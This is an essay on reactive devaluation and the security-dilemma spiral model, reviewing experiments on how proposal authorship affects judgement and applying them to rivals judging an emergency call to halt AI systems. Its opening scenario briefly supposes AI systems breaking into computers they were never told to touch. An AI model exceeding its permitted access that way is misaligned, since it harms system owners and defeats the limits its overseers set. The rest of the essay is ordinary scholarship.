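# Reactive Devaluation and the Spiral Model: How Rivals Misread Proposals for Restraint

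## What the two ideas say, and what an emergency halt call is

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value a proposal less because someone has offered it, especially an adversary. In the spiral model of conflict, states that want only to be safe frighten and provoke one another. Social psychologists at Stanford University described reactive devaluation in the 1980s, and historians and political scientists developed the spiral model between 1950 and 1978. Both ideas bear on how a government would judge a rival's call for restraint, including a call to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems in an emergency.

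Suppose that one morning a government tells its main rival that a certain class of AI systems has to stop today. It says its engineers have watched such systems break into computers that nobody had told them to touch, and the rival's companies run systems of the same design. The rival's leaders have until evening to answer. If they comply, they lose some days of work and perhaps avert a disaster if the warning is true, but if it is a trick, they switch off systems that their banks and armed forces use while the other side carries on. They have no time to send inspectors, and a government trying to trick them would use much the same words as a frightened one.

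An emergency halt call is a public or private call by a government or an AI developer to stop training or running certain AI systems at once because of an immediate danger. Training is the computation that produces a system, and running it is putting it to use. The party that makes the call is the proposer, and the party that has to judge it is the recipient. A halt call is a kind of restraint proposal, in which one side offers or asks that one or both rivals stop, limit or delay something that gives them power. Arms control treaties are another kind, but negotiators can spend years on a treaty and write inspections into it, while the recipient of a halt call has only hours to judge it.

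### Reactive devaluation

Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed reactive devaluation in 1988, after a 1986 street survey that asked Americans about nuclear disarmament. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) is a chapter on the idea in a book by an interdisciplinary Stanford group. The group wanted to explain why some conflicts drag on even though both sides would gain by settling them. Its examples ranged from strikes and lawsuits to the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union spent vast sums on an arms race when mutual de-escalation would have served both better.

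Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, recall how the book sorted obstacles to agreement into three kinds. Structural obstacles include the parties being unable to meet, or one having to concede first with no certainty that the other will follow. Tactical obstacles include bluffing and secrecy. The rest lie in how ordinary people perceive and judge, and include reactive devaluation, which Bland and Ross describe as a tendency to devalue concessions once they are actually "put on the table", especially by an adversary.

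On that description, a proposal can lose value both because it was offered and because of who offered it. A union may press all year for an extra week of holiday, then value it less once management agrees, and less still if it regards management as an enemy. Despite the word "devaluation", this is not necessarily a mistake. Management may have agreed because the week costs it little or because something worse is coming, so part of the fall in value can be sound inference.

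### The security dilemma, the spiral model and the deterrence model

The political scientist John Herz named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears attack and gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. The historian Herbert Butterfield took a similar view in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published the same year. He argued that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, whereas a historian looking back long afterwards often finds two parties that were each half in the right, put at cross-purposes by a "terrible predicament".

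Butterfield, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion, but Herz thought that adversaries could come to see each other's fear. If Butterfield was right, a halt call would not get a fair hearing, however it was worded.

The working definition comes from Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which says that a security dilemma exists when many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. This is rare in private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

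Jervis had already set out the spiral model in a 1976 book, alongside a rival account of how wars begin. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a 2017 course on American foreign policy, presents the two accounts as opposites. Under the spiral model, trouble starts when one side punishes or threatens the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other side, angry or afraid, widens its aims or becomes readier to fight. The punisher concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, so two states with only minor differences can end up at war. Under the deterrence model, trouble starts with a concession. The state that receives it concludes that threats work, makes further demands, and dismisses the conceder's later warnings until it has gone too far.

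Whether the spiral model or the deterrence model fits depends on the other state's aims. A security seeker would accept mutual restraint, while an expansionist would exploit the other side's restraint. The course handout adds that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors, and that standing firm against such a state may be more dangerous than conceding. The recipient of a halt call has to respond before it knows which kind of state sent it. If it rebuffs a frightened security seeker, it starts a spiral, and if it gives way to an expansionist, it invites the exploitation that the deterrence model predicts.

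Scholars disagree about whether a spiral requires a mistake. One lecturer, in another handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, prefers to reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treats the tragic spirals of security competition as something else. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), takes the security dilemma to be the rational foundation of the spiral model. On his account, states with compatible goals can end up in competition, and at war, while each reasons soundly from what it can see. This matters for halt calls because, if fear of a rival can be reasonable even when the rival means no harm, a suspicious answer to a truthful warning may contain no error.

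### Where the two processes meet

Reactive devaluation concerns a single judgement about a single offer. A psychologist can test for it between strangers in an afternoon, and it requires neither weapons nor a history of threats. A spiral develops over months or years as two sides' beliefs and actions reinforce each other, and it can do so from start to finish without anyone making an offer.

The two ideas meet when a state distrusts a rival's offer because of who made it and doesn't reply. Suppose the government that sent the morning message was telling the truth. The rival's leaders give the warning less weight because of who sent it, and they say nothing while their analysts look for a trick. The proposer knows that fear was its only motive and assumes the rival knows this too. The American foreign policy handout lists this kind of assumption among the psychological causes of spirals. A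 state believes that circumstances forced it to act, supposes that its opponent can see this, and so takes the opponent's hostility for unprovoked malice. The same habit would make the rival's silence look like a decision to keep racing despite knowing the danger. The proposer then restarts its own systems or puts its forces on alert. The rival's analysts take this as proof of a trick, and the rival will trust the next warning even less.

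Jervis finds the same loop in Rousseau's parable of the Stag Hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but when one voices doubt about his companions, they begin to doubt him and become more likely to leave their posts, which gives him more reason to leave his. In a halt call, an unanswered message creates doubt in the same way.

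### Three forms of halt call

Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, split the recipient's problem into a dilemma of interpretation (what the other side's actions mean) and a dilemma of response (whether to reassure or deter). They argue that the uncertainty arises because leaders can never fully know what their counterparts are thinking and because weapons are ambiguous. A shield looks defensive until somebody uses it with a sword, which is why Russian and Chinese planners have distrusted American missile defences. A halt is ambiguous in a similar way, since idle computers may mean that engineers are examining a dangerous system or that they are refitting it. How much the recipient can find out depends on what the proposer has said, and there are three possibilities.

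**"We have stopped."** The proposer reports its own conduct and apparently asks for nothing. The recipient can see the announcement and whatever else is public. If a commercial service goes offline, its customers notice within minutes, and satellite images or power use may give some sign that a large data centre is idle. But the recipient cannot tell from this whether the proposer is running another copy somewhere else, whether the stop ever covered a secret programme, or whether the work will resume tomorrow. It also cannot tell why the proposer stopped, since a developer may go offline because of a danger, a fault or a shortage of power. If the statement is true, the proposer has given up work, which counts in its favour. If nobody can check it, it is cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. An expansionist recipient might also believe every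 word and treat the stop as an opening, as the deterrence model would predict.

When the proposal is **"Let us both stop,"** the recipient knows everything about its own half of the bargain and very little about the proposer's half. Somebody must also go first, because neither side can confirm within hours that both have stopped together. In Jervis's terms, if the danger is real and threatens everyone, the situation resembles a Stag Hunt, and a joint stop is the best result for each side. If there is no danger, the recipient does best by carrying on alone while the proposer stands idle. That is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which, if it is played only once, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The recipient can't tell which game it is in unless it already knows whether the warning is true.

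A recipient can also fail to see the offer at all. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson worked out what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did. He left out the case in which neither built, and he favoured building. Even when both sides stop, each may believe it has given up more. Bland and Ross saw this with ceasefires. The stronger party feels it has lost a chance to dictate terms, while the weaker feels humiliated and fears the pause will make its disadvantage permanent. A joint halt in AI would also freeze a ranking, and both the side in front and the side behind could resent it.

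**"You must stop."** This demand concerns machines on the recipient's own territory, so the recipient can check it more easily than either of the other calls. If the proposer sends technical details, the recipient's engineers can try to reproduce the fault on their own system, if they have hours to spare and are willing to risk the test. The recipient cannot observe whether the proposer is still running similar systems or how it learned of the fault, and the obvious guess, espionage, will make the recipient less receptive to the message.

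The drawback that weighs against this advantage is a demand's tone. A demand carries at least a hint of threat, and that kind of pressure sets off the cycle in the spiral model. Bland and Ross report from their work in Northern Ireland and with Israelis and Palestinians that people stay closed to arguments whose acceptance would expose them to intolerable threat or humiliation. A government that publicly obeys a rival's order accepts a good deal of both. It may also worry about precedent, since yielding to a claim it regards as illegitimate invites more of them. Real calls may combine the forms. Saying "we have stopped, and you must" would at least remove the suspicion that the proposer wants only the other side to stop, to the extent that the recipient could confirm the proposer had stopped.

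### How far the reading would depart from the evidence

A recipient can doubt a halt call without misreading it. It misreads the call to the extent that its conclusion departs from what the evidence alone would justify, which can be calculated using probability theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the message the recipient saw a 20 per cent chance that its rival had real cause for alarm, and that a government with real cause is three times as likely to send such a message as a government without it. The message then triples the odds of real cause from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent. A recipient that instead lowers its estimate to 10 per cent is some 33 points below what the evidence supports, and has become less worried after receiving evidence of danger.

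If a frightened government and a scheming one would be equally likely to send the call, it carries no information about the sender's motives, and by this standard the recipient's view of those motives should not change. Jervis had noted that states unable to read a rival's motives from its weapons tend to assume the worst. Glaser replies that without new information their assessment ought to stay the same. Booth and Wheeler quote the opposite maxim from the political scientist Barry Posen, that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

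Posen's maxim is easier to defend as a rule for action than as a rule for belief. Jervis observes that a state which can survive being cheated has time to wait and see, while a vulnerable one may have to act at the first ambiguous sign. American officials disagreed about how vulnerable they were when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. A recipient with little margin could rate a halt call at a fair 43 per cent and still refuse it, because it could not risk the other 57. An outside observer could not tell its refusal from that of a government that had put the figure at 10.

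## Experiments in which the same proposal is given different authors

Psychologists can partly avoid this difficulty by writing one proposal, putting different names on it, and randomly assigning each reader one of the names. The groups should then differ only in the name they see, so any large difference in how they rate the proposal must come from the name. That difference is the source gap. Some experimenters compare the adversary's version with a neutral author's, and others compare it with a version from the reader's own side. The second comparison usually gives a larger gap, because people favour their own leaders as well as marking down an opponent.

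A source gap measures how much people's judgment of a proposal changes when they see its author's name, and some of that change may be sound inference, as with the union's extra week of holiday.

### The street survey of 1986

The survey that started this research used a real plan proposed by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once, then keep cutting these and their shorter-range weapons for about fifteen years, until neither country had any left. Interviewers stopped Americans on the pavement and described the plan, telling some that it was Gorbachev's, others that it was President Reagan's, and the rest that a group of strategy analysts had written it. The researchers counted only people who said they had not heard of the plan before.

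Ross reports that 90 per cent of respondents thought the plan either even-handed or good for the United States when the interviewers named Reagan as its author, 80 per cent when they named the analysts, and 44 per cent when they named Gorbachev. Support under Gorbachev's name was therefore 36 points lower than under a neutral author's and 46 points lower than under the respondents' own leader's. The 46-point gap overstates the effect of an enemy's name because it includes the 10 points that Reagan's name added.

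Gorbachev's name had a larger effect than Reagan's, but the difference was smaller than the shifts of 36 and 10 percentage points suggest. Because 80 per cent already approved of the analysts' plan, Reagan's name could have added at most 20 points, while Gorbachev's could have taken away 80. Odds allow a fairer comparison. Reagan's name a little more than doubled the odds of a favourable answer, from 4:1 to 9:1, while Gorbachev's cut them to about 0.8:1, a fivefold fall.

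The neutral version has a weakness too. It attributed the proposal to unnamed strategy analysts, and American respondents in 1986 may well have pictured American ones. If so, the 36-point gap partly reflects trust in their own side, and the penalty for a hostile author is smaller than it looks.

People judged whom the plan favoured but were not asked whether they would sign it. Someone can think an enemy's plan slightly favours the enemy and still want it if the alternative is an arms race. Even when the plan was attributed to Gorbachev, more than two in five people called it fair or better.

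### Offers from a university

The street survey changed two things at once. Gorbachev was both an adversary and a party to the deal who could offer to carry out half of it, while the analysts could only suggest an idea. Some of the 36-point gap may therefore come from the plan being an actual offer, regardless of who made it.

A dispute on the Stanford campus let Stillinger, Ross and their colleagues study that part by itself. Students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa, then under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises. Under "specific divestment", Stanford would immediately sell its holdings in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under the "deadline plan", a committee of students and trustees would monitor progress against apartheid, and Stanford would sell all the disputed shares two years later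 if the committee was not satisfied.

One group of students read that the university was about to adopt specific divestment. Another read that it was about to adopt the deadline plan, and a control group had no reason to expect either. All of them then said which plan was the bigger concession. Specific divestment was the choice of 69 per cent of the control group, 85 per cent of the students who had read that the deadline plan was coming, and only 40 per cent of those who had read that specific divestment was coming.

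Each plan looked smaller once the university seemed ready to grant it. Compared with the control group, specific divestment lost 29 points when it was the plan on offer and gained 16 when the other plan was on offer. The two shifts are closer in size when measured in odds, which were divided by about 3.3 in the first case and multiplied by about 2.5 in the second, as one would expect if a single process caused both. Hostility to the proposer's name cannot explain either shift, because the university was Stanford for all three groups.

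The students ranked the plans, though, and a ranking doesn't show which plan's appeal changed. A student who chose the deadline plan after hearing that specific divestment was coming may have thought less of specific divestment, or may have thought more of the deadline plan because it was no longer available. Either change would have the same effect on a recipient deciding whether to accept, since the offer it received would seem worse than the one it didn't. But if the cause is that withheld plans gain value, a proposer might do better to make one offer and never mention the alternatives.

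The same research programme included a laboratory experiment in which students negotiated with a counterpart instead of only reading about an offer. The effect there was modest. This result deserves more attention than it usually gets, since people who cite reactive devaluation mostly cite the surveys. Negotiators exchange arguments and may get some sense of what the other person wants, so they know more than who made the proposal. If the proposal's source matters less once people have such information, the surveys will overstate the effect between governments that talk to each other. They may be a better guide to an emergency, when the recipient has a short message and little else.

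In the third test, the researchers asked students to rate possible plans before the university announced its decision and again afterwards. Students rated the university's plan lower after the university had offered it. Unlike the survey, this test used a real offer, but it lacked random assignment. Between the two ratings, students could have heard activists attack the plan or followed events in South Africa, and either might have lowered the ratings without reactive devaluation.

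*The Grass Is Always Greener*, a 1994 manuscript by Mark Lepper, Ross and two colleagues, then moved further from politics, with role-play studies in which the other party was a professor. Students rated a proposal lower when the professor offered it, even though they did not see the professor as an opponent. A proposal can evidently lose some value just by being offered, whoever offers it. If the result holds, a government that sends its call for a halt through a friendly country or a respected institution would avoid the loss caused by hostility, but its proposal would still be devalued somewhat.

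### Peace plans with the wrong name on them

The best evidence on people in a live conflict comes from Israel. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies using real peace proposals written by the two sides.

In the first study, Israeli Jews read a plan by their own government. Those who believed that the Palestinians had written it rated it lower than those who knew its true origin. No group saw the plan attributed to a neutral author, so the study cannot separate distrust of the Palestinians from loyalty to the Israeli government. In the street survey, Reagan's name added 10 of the 46 points, which suggests that most of the gap in the Israeli study may be distrust, but that is a guess based on a different country and conflict.

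The second study used a Palestinian plan instead of an Israeli one, and its readers included both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs. Each group devalued the plan when they thought the other side had written it. Including both groups helps because, with only Jewish readers, the result could have been attributed to something in Israeli politics or in the experience of the stronger party.

The same study showed that nationality is a poor guide to who counts as an adversary. Israel's government at the time was dovish, willing to trade concessions for peace. When Arab readers and Jewish hawks believed a proposal came from that government, they saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side, but Jewish doves did not. A call for a halt would meet the same difficulty at home, where the governing party's opponents may hear their own leader's warning as a surrender to the rival.

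In the third study the researchers looked at how readers interpret a proposal's terms, on the idea that the same clause can mean different things depending on who wrote it. The studies give little reason to think that precise drafting would remove the problem by leaving less to interpret. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, point out that in the Israeli research the author's identity still mattered even when readers had a detailed description of the plan.

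Maoz later varied the person who presents an offer as well as the country behind it. In *The Women and Peace Hypothesis*, Jewish Israelis judged a compromise attributed to male or female negotiators from the Israeli or Palestinian side. They saw the Palestinian women as warmer and more trustworthy, but less assertive, than the men offering the same proposal. Nationality alone therefore did not determine how participants saw a negotiator. This means that a difference between sources measured in one experiment will not transfer neatly to a case where someone else represents the same country.

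### When the other side likes the deal

People can value a proposal less when an adversary welcomes it, even if the adversary didn't write it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Maoz (2006) had Israeli Jews read a news story about a concession that Israel had offered. In one version the Palestinians had accepted it, and in the other they had rejected it. Readers viewed the concession more favorably when the Palestinians had rejected it.

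The author was the readers' own government in both versions, so only the opponent's answer can explain the difference. The effect appeared among doves but not hawks. One possible reason is that hawks disliked any concession, so their support was already low, whereas doves were open to the idea and could still turn against it. Similarly, if a government proposes that both sides stop their AI systems and the rival agrees within the hour, some of the government's own supporters may conclude from the quick agreement that it has given too much away.

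Malhotra and Ginges looked for a similar effect in a larger sample and did not find it. They started from the fixed-pie assumption, the belief that whatever one side gains the other must lose. The American congressman Floyd Spence once applied this belief to arms limitation, reasoning that the Russians would accept only a treaty that served their interests and that such a treaty could not serve America's. If Israelis think like Spence, they would turn against a peace agreement on hearing that most Palestinians support it.

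The agreement was the Geneva Accords, a plan for two states that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003. In the spring of 2006 a polling firm telephoned 450 Israelis and asked them to imagine the results of two recent polls, one of Israelis and one of Palestinians. Each poll had one of three results: majority support for the accords, majority opposition, or no information. Each person heard one of the nine possible combinations, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage in each group who said they would vote for the accords.

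| | Most Palestinians support | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most Israelis support** | 59.2 | 58.3 | 54.2 |
| **No information on Israelis** | 49.0 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| **Most Israelis oppose** | 36.0 | 29.8 | 52.1 |

Other Israelis' opinions clearly mattered. Averaged across the columns, the vote for the accords was 57 per cent when most Israelis supported them and 39 per cent when most opposed them. Palestinian opinion made almost no difference on average. The vote was 48.1 per cent when most Palestinians were in favour and 51.7 per cent when most were against. Reactive devaluation predicts a gap in this direction, but 3.6 points is well within what chance would produce. The percentages imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 points in the opposite direction to about 15 points in the predicted one. A source gap as large as the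 street survey's would have been easy to detect in this sample, but one of 10 points could have been missed.

The bottom row of the table shows a pattern that is not visible in the averages. Among people who heard that most Israelis opposed the accords, 52.1 per cent would vote for them if most Palestinians were also opposed, but only 36.0 per cent would if most Palestinians were in favour. This looks like reactive devaluation, confined to people who already had reason to doubt the deal. With about fifty people in each group, though, chance would produce a gap of 16 points roughly one time in ten.

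Malhotra and Ginges explain the pattern differently. They argue that people want an agreement that both sides will carry out, and that a deal which one side loves and the other hates is likely to collapse. On this view people prefer balance, even if it means that both sides are equally disappointed. Their figures give this some support. Of the people who heard matching polls, 55 per cent would vote for the accords, compared with 46 per cent of those who heard polls that differed. Those who heard matching polls were also more likely to think that both sides would carry the agreement out. The difference in votes fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Most of it comes from the bottom row, where the balanced group was some 19 points above the average of the other two. In the other two rows the gap was only about 4 points.

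There are reasons not to treat this as a refutation of the earlier work. The researchers varied who supported the agreement but not who wrote it, and because both sides had negotiated it, no version had an enemy as sole author. The telephone respondents were also not very convinced by the imaginary polls. Those told that most Palestinians supported the accords rated their agreement that this was so at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those told the opposite. A half-point difference in belief leaves little room for reactive devaluation. But the poll of Israelis also moved belief about Israeli opinion by only half a point, and it shifted votes by 18 points, so weak belief cannot be the whole explanation for the missing Palestinian effect.

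Political leaning had no consistent effect across the Israeli studies. In 2002, hawks devalued a plan from their own dovish government. In the news-report experiment, it was the doves who responded to the Palestinians' answer. Malhotra and Ginges measured hawkishness by asking whether Israel should ever give up the West Bank, and found that hawks liked the accords less but reacted to the polls in the same way as everyone else. The three tests involved different questions, so the results do not strictly contradict one another, but they make it unsafe to predict which faction in a government would be more biased in judging a rival's call.

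### Double standards and lawsuits

In the early 1960s, long before reactive devaluation had a name, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American university students about similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that they judged the Soviet actions more harshly. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, repeated the study with 320 college freshmen and 50 actions that both countries had recently taken. The students almost always approved of the actions when the United States had taken them, and usually did not when the Soviet Union had.

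Oskamp and Hartry also used factor analysis, a method that groups items people tend to rate alike. For both countries, the largest group consisted of warlike or hostile acts. The three smaller groups for one country had little in common with those for the other. The students therefore grouped American and Soviet conduct differently, as well as scoring it differently.

*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) describes parallel questionnaires given to American and French-Canadian students, which combined some of Oskamp's original items with several new ones on relations between the superpowers. Both groups showed the double standard, the Americans more strongly. Gender, education and party affiliation made little difference. Simple national loyalty cannot explain the Canadians' double standard, because they were not rating their own country or leaders. They were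 not neutral, however, since Canada was an American ally throughout the Cold War. An allied government may likewise discount a call for a halt from the other bloc, though less than that bloc's main rival would.

This is the only part of the evidence that researchers have repeated across three decades with much the same result. Malhotra and Ginges cite Oskamp's first paper as evidence that negotiators prefer their own offers to the other party's, but his students rated actions, not offers. Two identical acts by different states can have different purposes and consequences, so a student may have good reasons to approve of one navy's manoeuvres and fear another's. Offers with identical terms leave less room for such reasons, though they leave some.

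Two American legal scholars, Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), tested whether the same habits keep lawsuits going. *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement* reports their nine laboratory experiments, with nearly 450 people in all, on what besides money affects the choice between a settlement and a trial. Reactive devaluation was one of three processes they examined. They concluded that psychological barriers can influence the choice, and that how strongly they do so depends on the circumstances. The work is relevant here mainly because it came from outside Ross's circle and concerned a different kind of dispute.

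The experiments were small, however. The nine had 450 participants in total, or about fifty each, which leaves twenty-five on each side of a two-way comparison. If half of all people would accept a settlement from a neutral source and 30 per cent would accept it from their opponent, an experiment of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. A positive result would therefore be informative, but failing to find a difference would be very weak evidence that none exists.

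### How far to trust the numbers

The most famous figures in this literature come from studies that were never published in full in a journal. Stillinger and three colleagues described their studies in a manuscript that was under review at a leading psychology journal in 1991, and later researchers have had to rely mainly on the account in Ross's chapter. The professor studies are also an unpublished manuscript. Ross's account may be entirely accurate, but a reader who wants to check the wording, or find out what happened to the respondents the researchers excluded, has far less information than in the paper by Malhotra and Ginges, which gives the size of every group.

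Small samples can also inflate the effects that get published. Suppose the true source gap against a neutral author were 15 points, and a researcher tested it with forty people per version. By the usual standard, the result would be significant only if the observed gap were about 20 points or more. Every study that passed the test would therefore overstate the effect, and those that failed would be less likely to appear in a book or journal, so the results people remember would be the inflated ones. With samples of this size, even an observed gap of 36 points would be uncertain by about 20 points in either direction.

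There appears to be no preregistered direct replication of the 1986 survey or the divestment studies, meaning a repeat in which the researchers publicly commit to their predictions and analysis before collecting data. No one appears to have published a meta-analysis that pools the experiments into one estimate either. Most of the positive findings about offers come from studies that Ross, Maoz or both worked on. The independent test with the fullest published data, by Malhotra and Ginges, found no overall effect of the adversary's approval, but it did not vary authorship.

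The direction of the effect is better established than its size. It appeared among American pedestrians, Stanford students, and both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel, in experiments that randomly assigned which author's name each participant saw. The 36-point gap is better treated as the top of the plausible range, because the laboratory negotiation found a modest effect and small studies tend to exaggerate. A typical gap of 10 to 25 points relative to a neutral author would fit this evidence, but that range is a judgement, and nobody has calculated it from pooled data.

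The people in these experiments also had nothing at stake. A pedestrian who calls Gorbachev's plan a bad deal may simply be telling a stranger which side he is on. If so, the source gap would be larger in a survey than in a decision with consequences. But fear could make the gap larger among officials, because a minister who might be blamed for trusting the enemy has a reason for suspicion that the pedestrian lacks. Experiments on officials would be needed to find out whether they behave differently.

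These experiments are also limited because participants judged only bargains, concessions and past actions. None of the researchers gave people a warning of danger and varied who had sent it. A warning contains a factual claim about what a system will do, and engineers can sometimes test that claim regardless of who made it. A call for an emergency halt combines such a claim with a request for restraint. The source might affect reactions to the warning less than reactions to the request, provided the recipient has time to run the test.

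## Why an adversary's offer looks worse, and how much of that is reasonable

Engineers can sometimes check a warning, but recipients have no similar test for whom an offer favours, so they rely partly on who made it. Researchers have suggested several causes for the resulting source gap. One is a reasonable inference, since a proposer chooses what to offer and a recipient can learn something from that choice. Anyone who wants to call the rest a bias has to work out how much of the gap this inference explains.

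### What an offer reveals

A government proposes the plans that suit it and keeps the others to itself, so a recipient that cannot fully judge a plan from its terms may reasonably take its source into account. Similarly, a buyer has reason to think less of a used car if the dealer accepts the first bid. Ross conceded in his 1995 chapter that treating authorship as information does not break any rule of reasoning. Malhotra and Ginges cite him on this point and agree that believing "what is good for them is bad for us" can be reasonable when a proposal's value is uncertain.

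A simple model gives the size of the reasonable discount. Let X be what an offer is worth to the proposer and Y what it is worth to the recipient, where zero is the value of no deal. Suppose that, across all the offers the proposer could make, X and Y are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve), with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation r, which measures how closely the two sides' interests align. At r = 1 whatever helps one side helps the other equally, at r = 0 their gains are unrelated, and at r = −1 every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Suppose also that the proposer makes only offers that benefit it. A recipient that receives an offer then knows only that X is above zero.

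Under these assumptions, Y equals r times X plus a random part that is independent of X and averages zero. Offers where X is positive make up the upper half of a bell curve, so X averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, among them. The recipient's expected value from such an offer is therefore about 0.80 × r, and the chance that the offer benefits the recipient at all is one half plus arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation r | Expected value to the recipient | Chance that the offer benefits the recipient |
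|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.80 | 0% |
| −0.5 | −0.40 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | 67% |

If the two sides' interests are directly opposed (r = −1), the recipient should lower its estimate of the offer by 0.80 of a standard deviation on learning who proposed it. If their interests are unrelated (r = 0), it should make no change, however much it dislikes the proposer. At r = 0.5 it should raise its estimate by 0.40, since a plan that suits the proposer probably suits the recipient too. Bias is the difference between this adjustment and the one the recipient actually makes. A recipient that marks an offer down by 0.60 when r is −0.5 has made a reasonable deduction of 0.40 and a biased one of 0.20.

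The figure of 0.80 depends on how selective the proposer is. If it makes only offers worth at least one standard deviation to itself, the multiplier rises to about 1.53, and a directly opposed recipient should discount almost twice as heavily. Reading the terms reduces the proper discount. If the recipient has studied a plan closely enough to halve its uncertainty (to a standard deviation of 0.5) and finds the terms neutral, the discount falls from 0.80 to 0.40 at r = −1, and from 0.40 to about 0.11 at r = −0.5. A government that has six months to study a treaty draft therefore has much less reason to care who wrote it than one that has an evening to judge a short message.

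The model fails when the proposer doesn't expect acceptance. A government that wants credit for generosity may offer something it would hate to carry out because it expects its rival to refuse. In that case, the offer isn't evidence that the plan suits the government, and the rival might do very well by accepting.

The same arithmetic shows why comparisons with the reader's own side are hard to interpret. Suppose an American thinks that her president's interests correlate with hers at 0.8 and a Soviet leader's at −0.3. She should raise her estimate of a plan's value by 0.64 standard deviations if the president proposed it and lower it by 0.24 if the Soviet leader did. Her two estimates would differ by 0.88 standard deviations even if she had no bias.

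Comparing an adversary with a neutral author is cleaner, and on that comparison the 1986 street survey hints at some bias, though the result could be explained without it. If opinions of the plan followed a bell curve, the fall in approval from the analysts' version to Gorbachev's would correspond to a shift of about one standard deviation. In the basic model, even a completely zero-sum rivalry would justify a shift of only 0.80, and respondents had heard the terms, which should have reduced the discount. But a larger shift would be justified if Gorbachev was choosy about what he offered, or if people pictured the analysts as American and so rated their version more favourably. The comparison with the model is also rough, because the spread of opinion among pedestrians is not the same as the spread of value among possible plans.

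### Zero-sum thinking

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that r is −1 or close to it. Congressman Spence's argument against any arms treaty the Russians would accept would be correct if that belief were true. It was false of nuclear arms, since both countries would have lost a nuclear war and both were paying for the weapons. A recipient that sets r at −1 when the evidence supports 0.5 will value an offer at −0.80 instead of +0.40. This error of 1.20 standard deviations can occur without ill will or a mistake in arithmetic.

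Malhotra and Ginges call zero-sum beliefs a "bias" only when they persist even though both sides could gain. They cite many studies in which negotiators held such beliefs before, during and even after bargaining. In their own telephone experiment, they found no general sign that Israelis valued an agreement less because Palestinians liked it, so such beliefs may be common without always determining how people vote.

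Evidence from the same conflict suggests that zero-sum thinking is distinct from hostile feeling. Maoz and McCauley (2005), in *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*, surveyed a representative sample of 550 Israeli Jewish adults about solutions under public discussion in 2002. Those who thought that Palestinians could gain only at Israel's expense were more likely to oppose compromise, but this view was not strongly related to how people felt about Palestinians. Sympathy for Palestinians predicted support for compromise even after accounting for zero-sum views, while fear of Palestinians, surprisingly, did not. A poll cannot show whether the zero-sum view came first, and some opponents of compromise may have adopted it to justify a position they already held. But if zero-sum thinking and hostility are separate, a leader could discount everything a rival proposes without hating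 the rival.

### Dislike of the author

People may also rate an offer lower because they dislike the person making it, even when the dislike has no bearing on the terms. The street survey cannot isolate this effect, because Gorbachev was both unpopular and the head of a state with opposing interests. Isolating it requires an experiment that creates a quarrel unrelated to the proposal.

*Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) tested something close to this. Participants heard a moral statement and an unrelated economic recommendation. They were much less inclined to follow the economic advice when the same speaker's moral position clashed with their own. Most of this effect disappeared when the statement and the advice came from different speakers, so it was not simply a result of the clash putting people in a bad mood. Moral agreement made participants little or no more inclined to follow the speaker's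 advice. The paper's explanation is that people associate the advice with the speaker's group and hesitate to do what the other group does.

Some of this effect could still be reasonable, since a listener may think that a person with poor moral judgement probably has poor judgement about money as well. But that link is much weaker than the one between a rival's interests and its arms proposal, so most of the effect is hard to call sound reasoning. If the effect carries over to governments, a quarrel about trade or human rights could lower a rival's trust in an unrelated technical warning.

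### Rereading ambiguous terms

Readers can take the same words to describe different plans. In experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1948, students who learned that their peers disliked "politicians" thought of corrupt officials, while students who learned that their peers admired politicians thought of statesmen such as Franklin Roosevelt. The two groups judged politicians differently because they had different people in mind.

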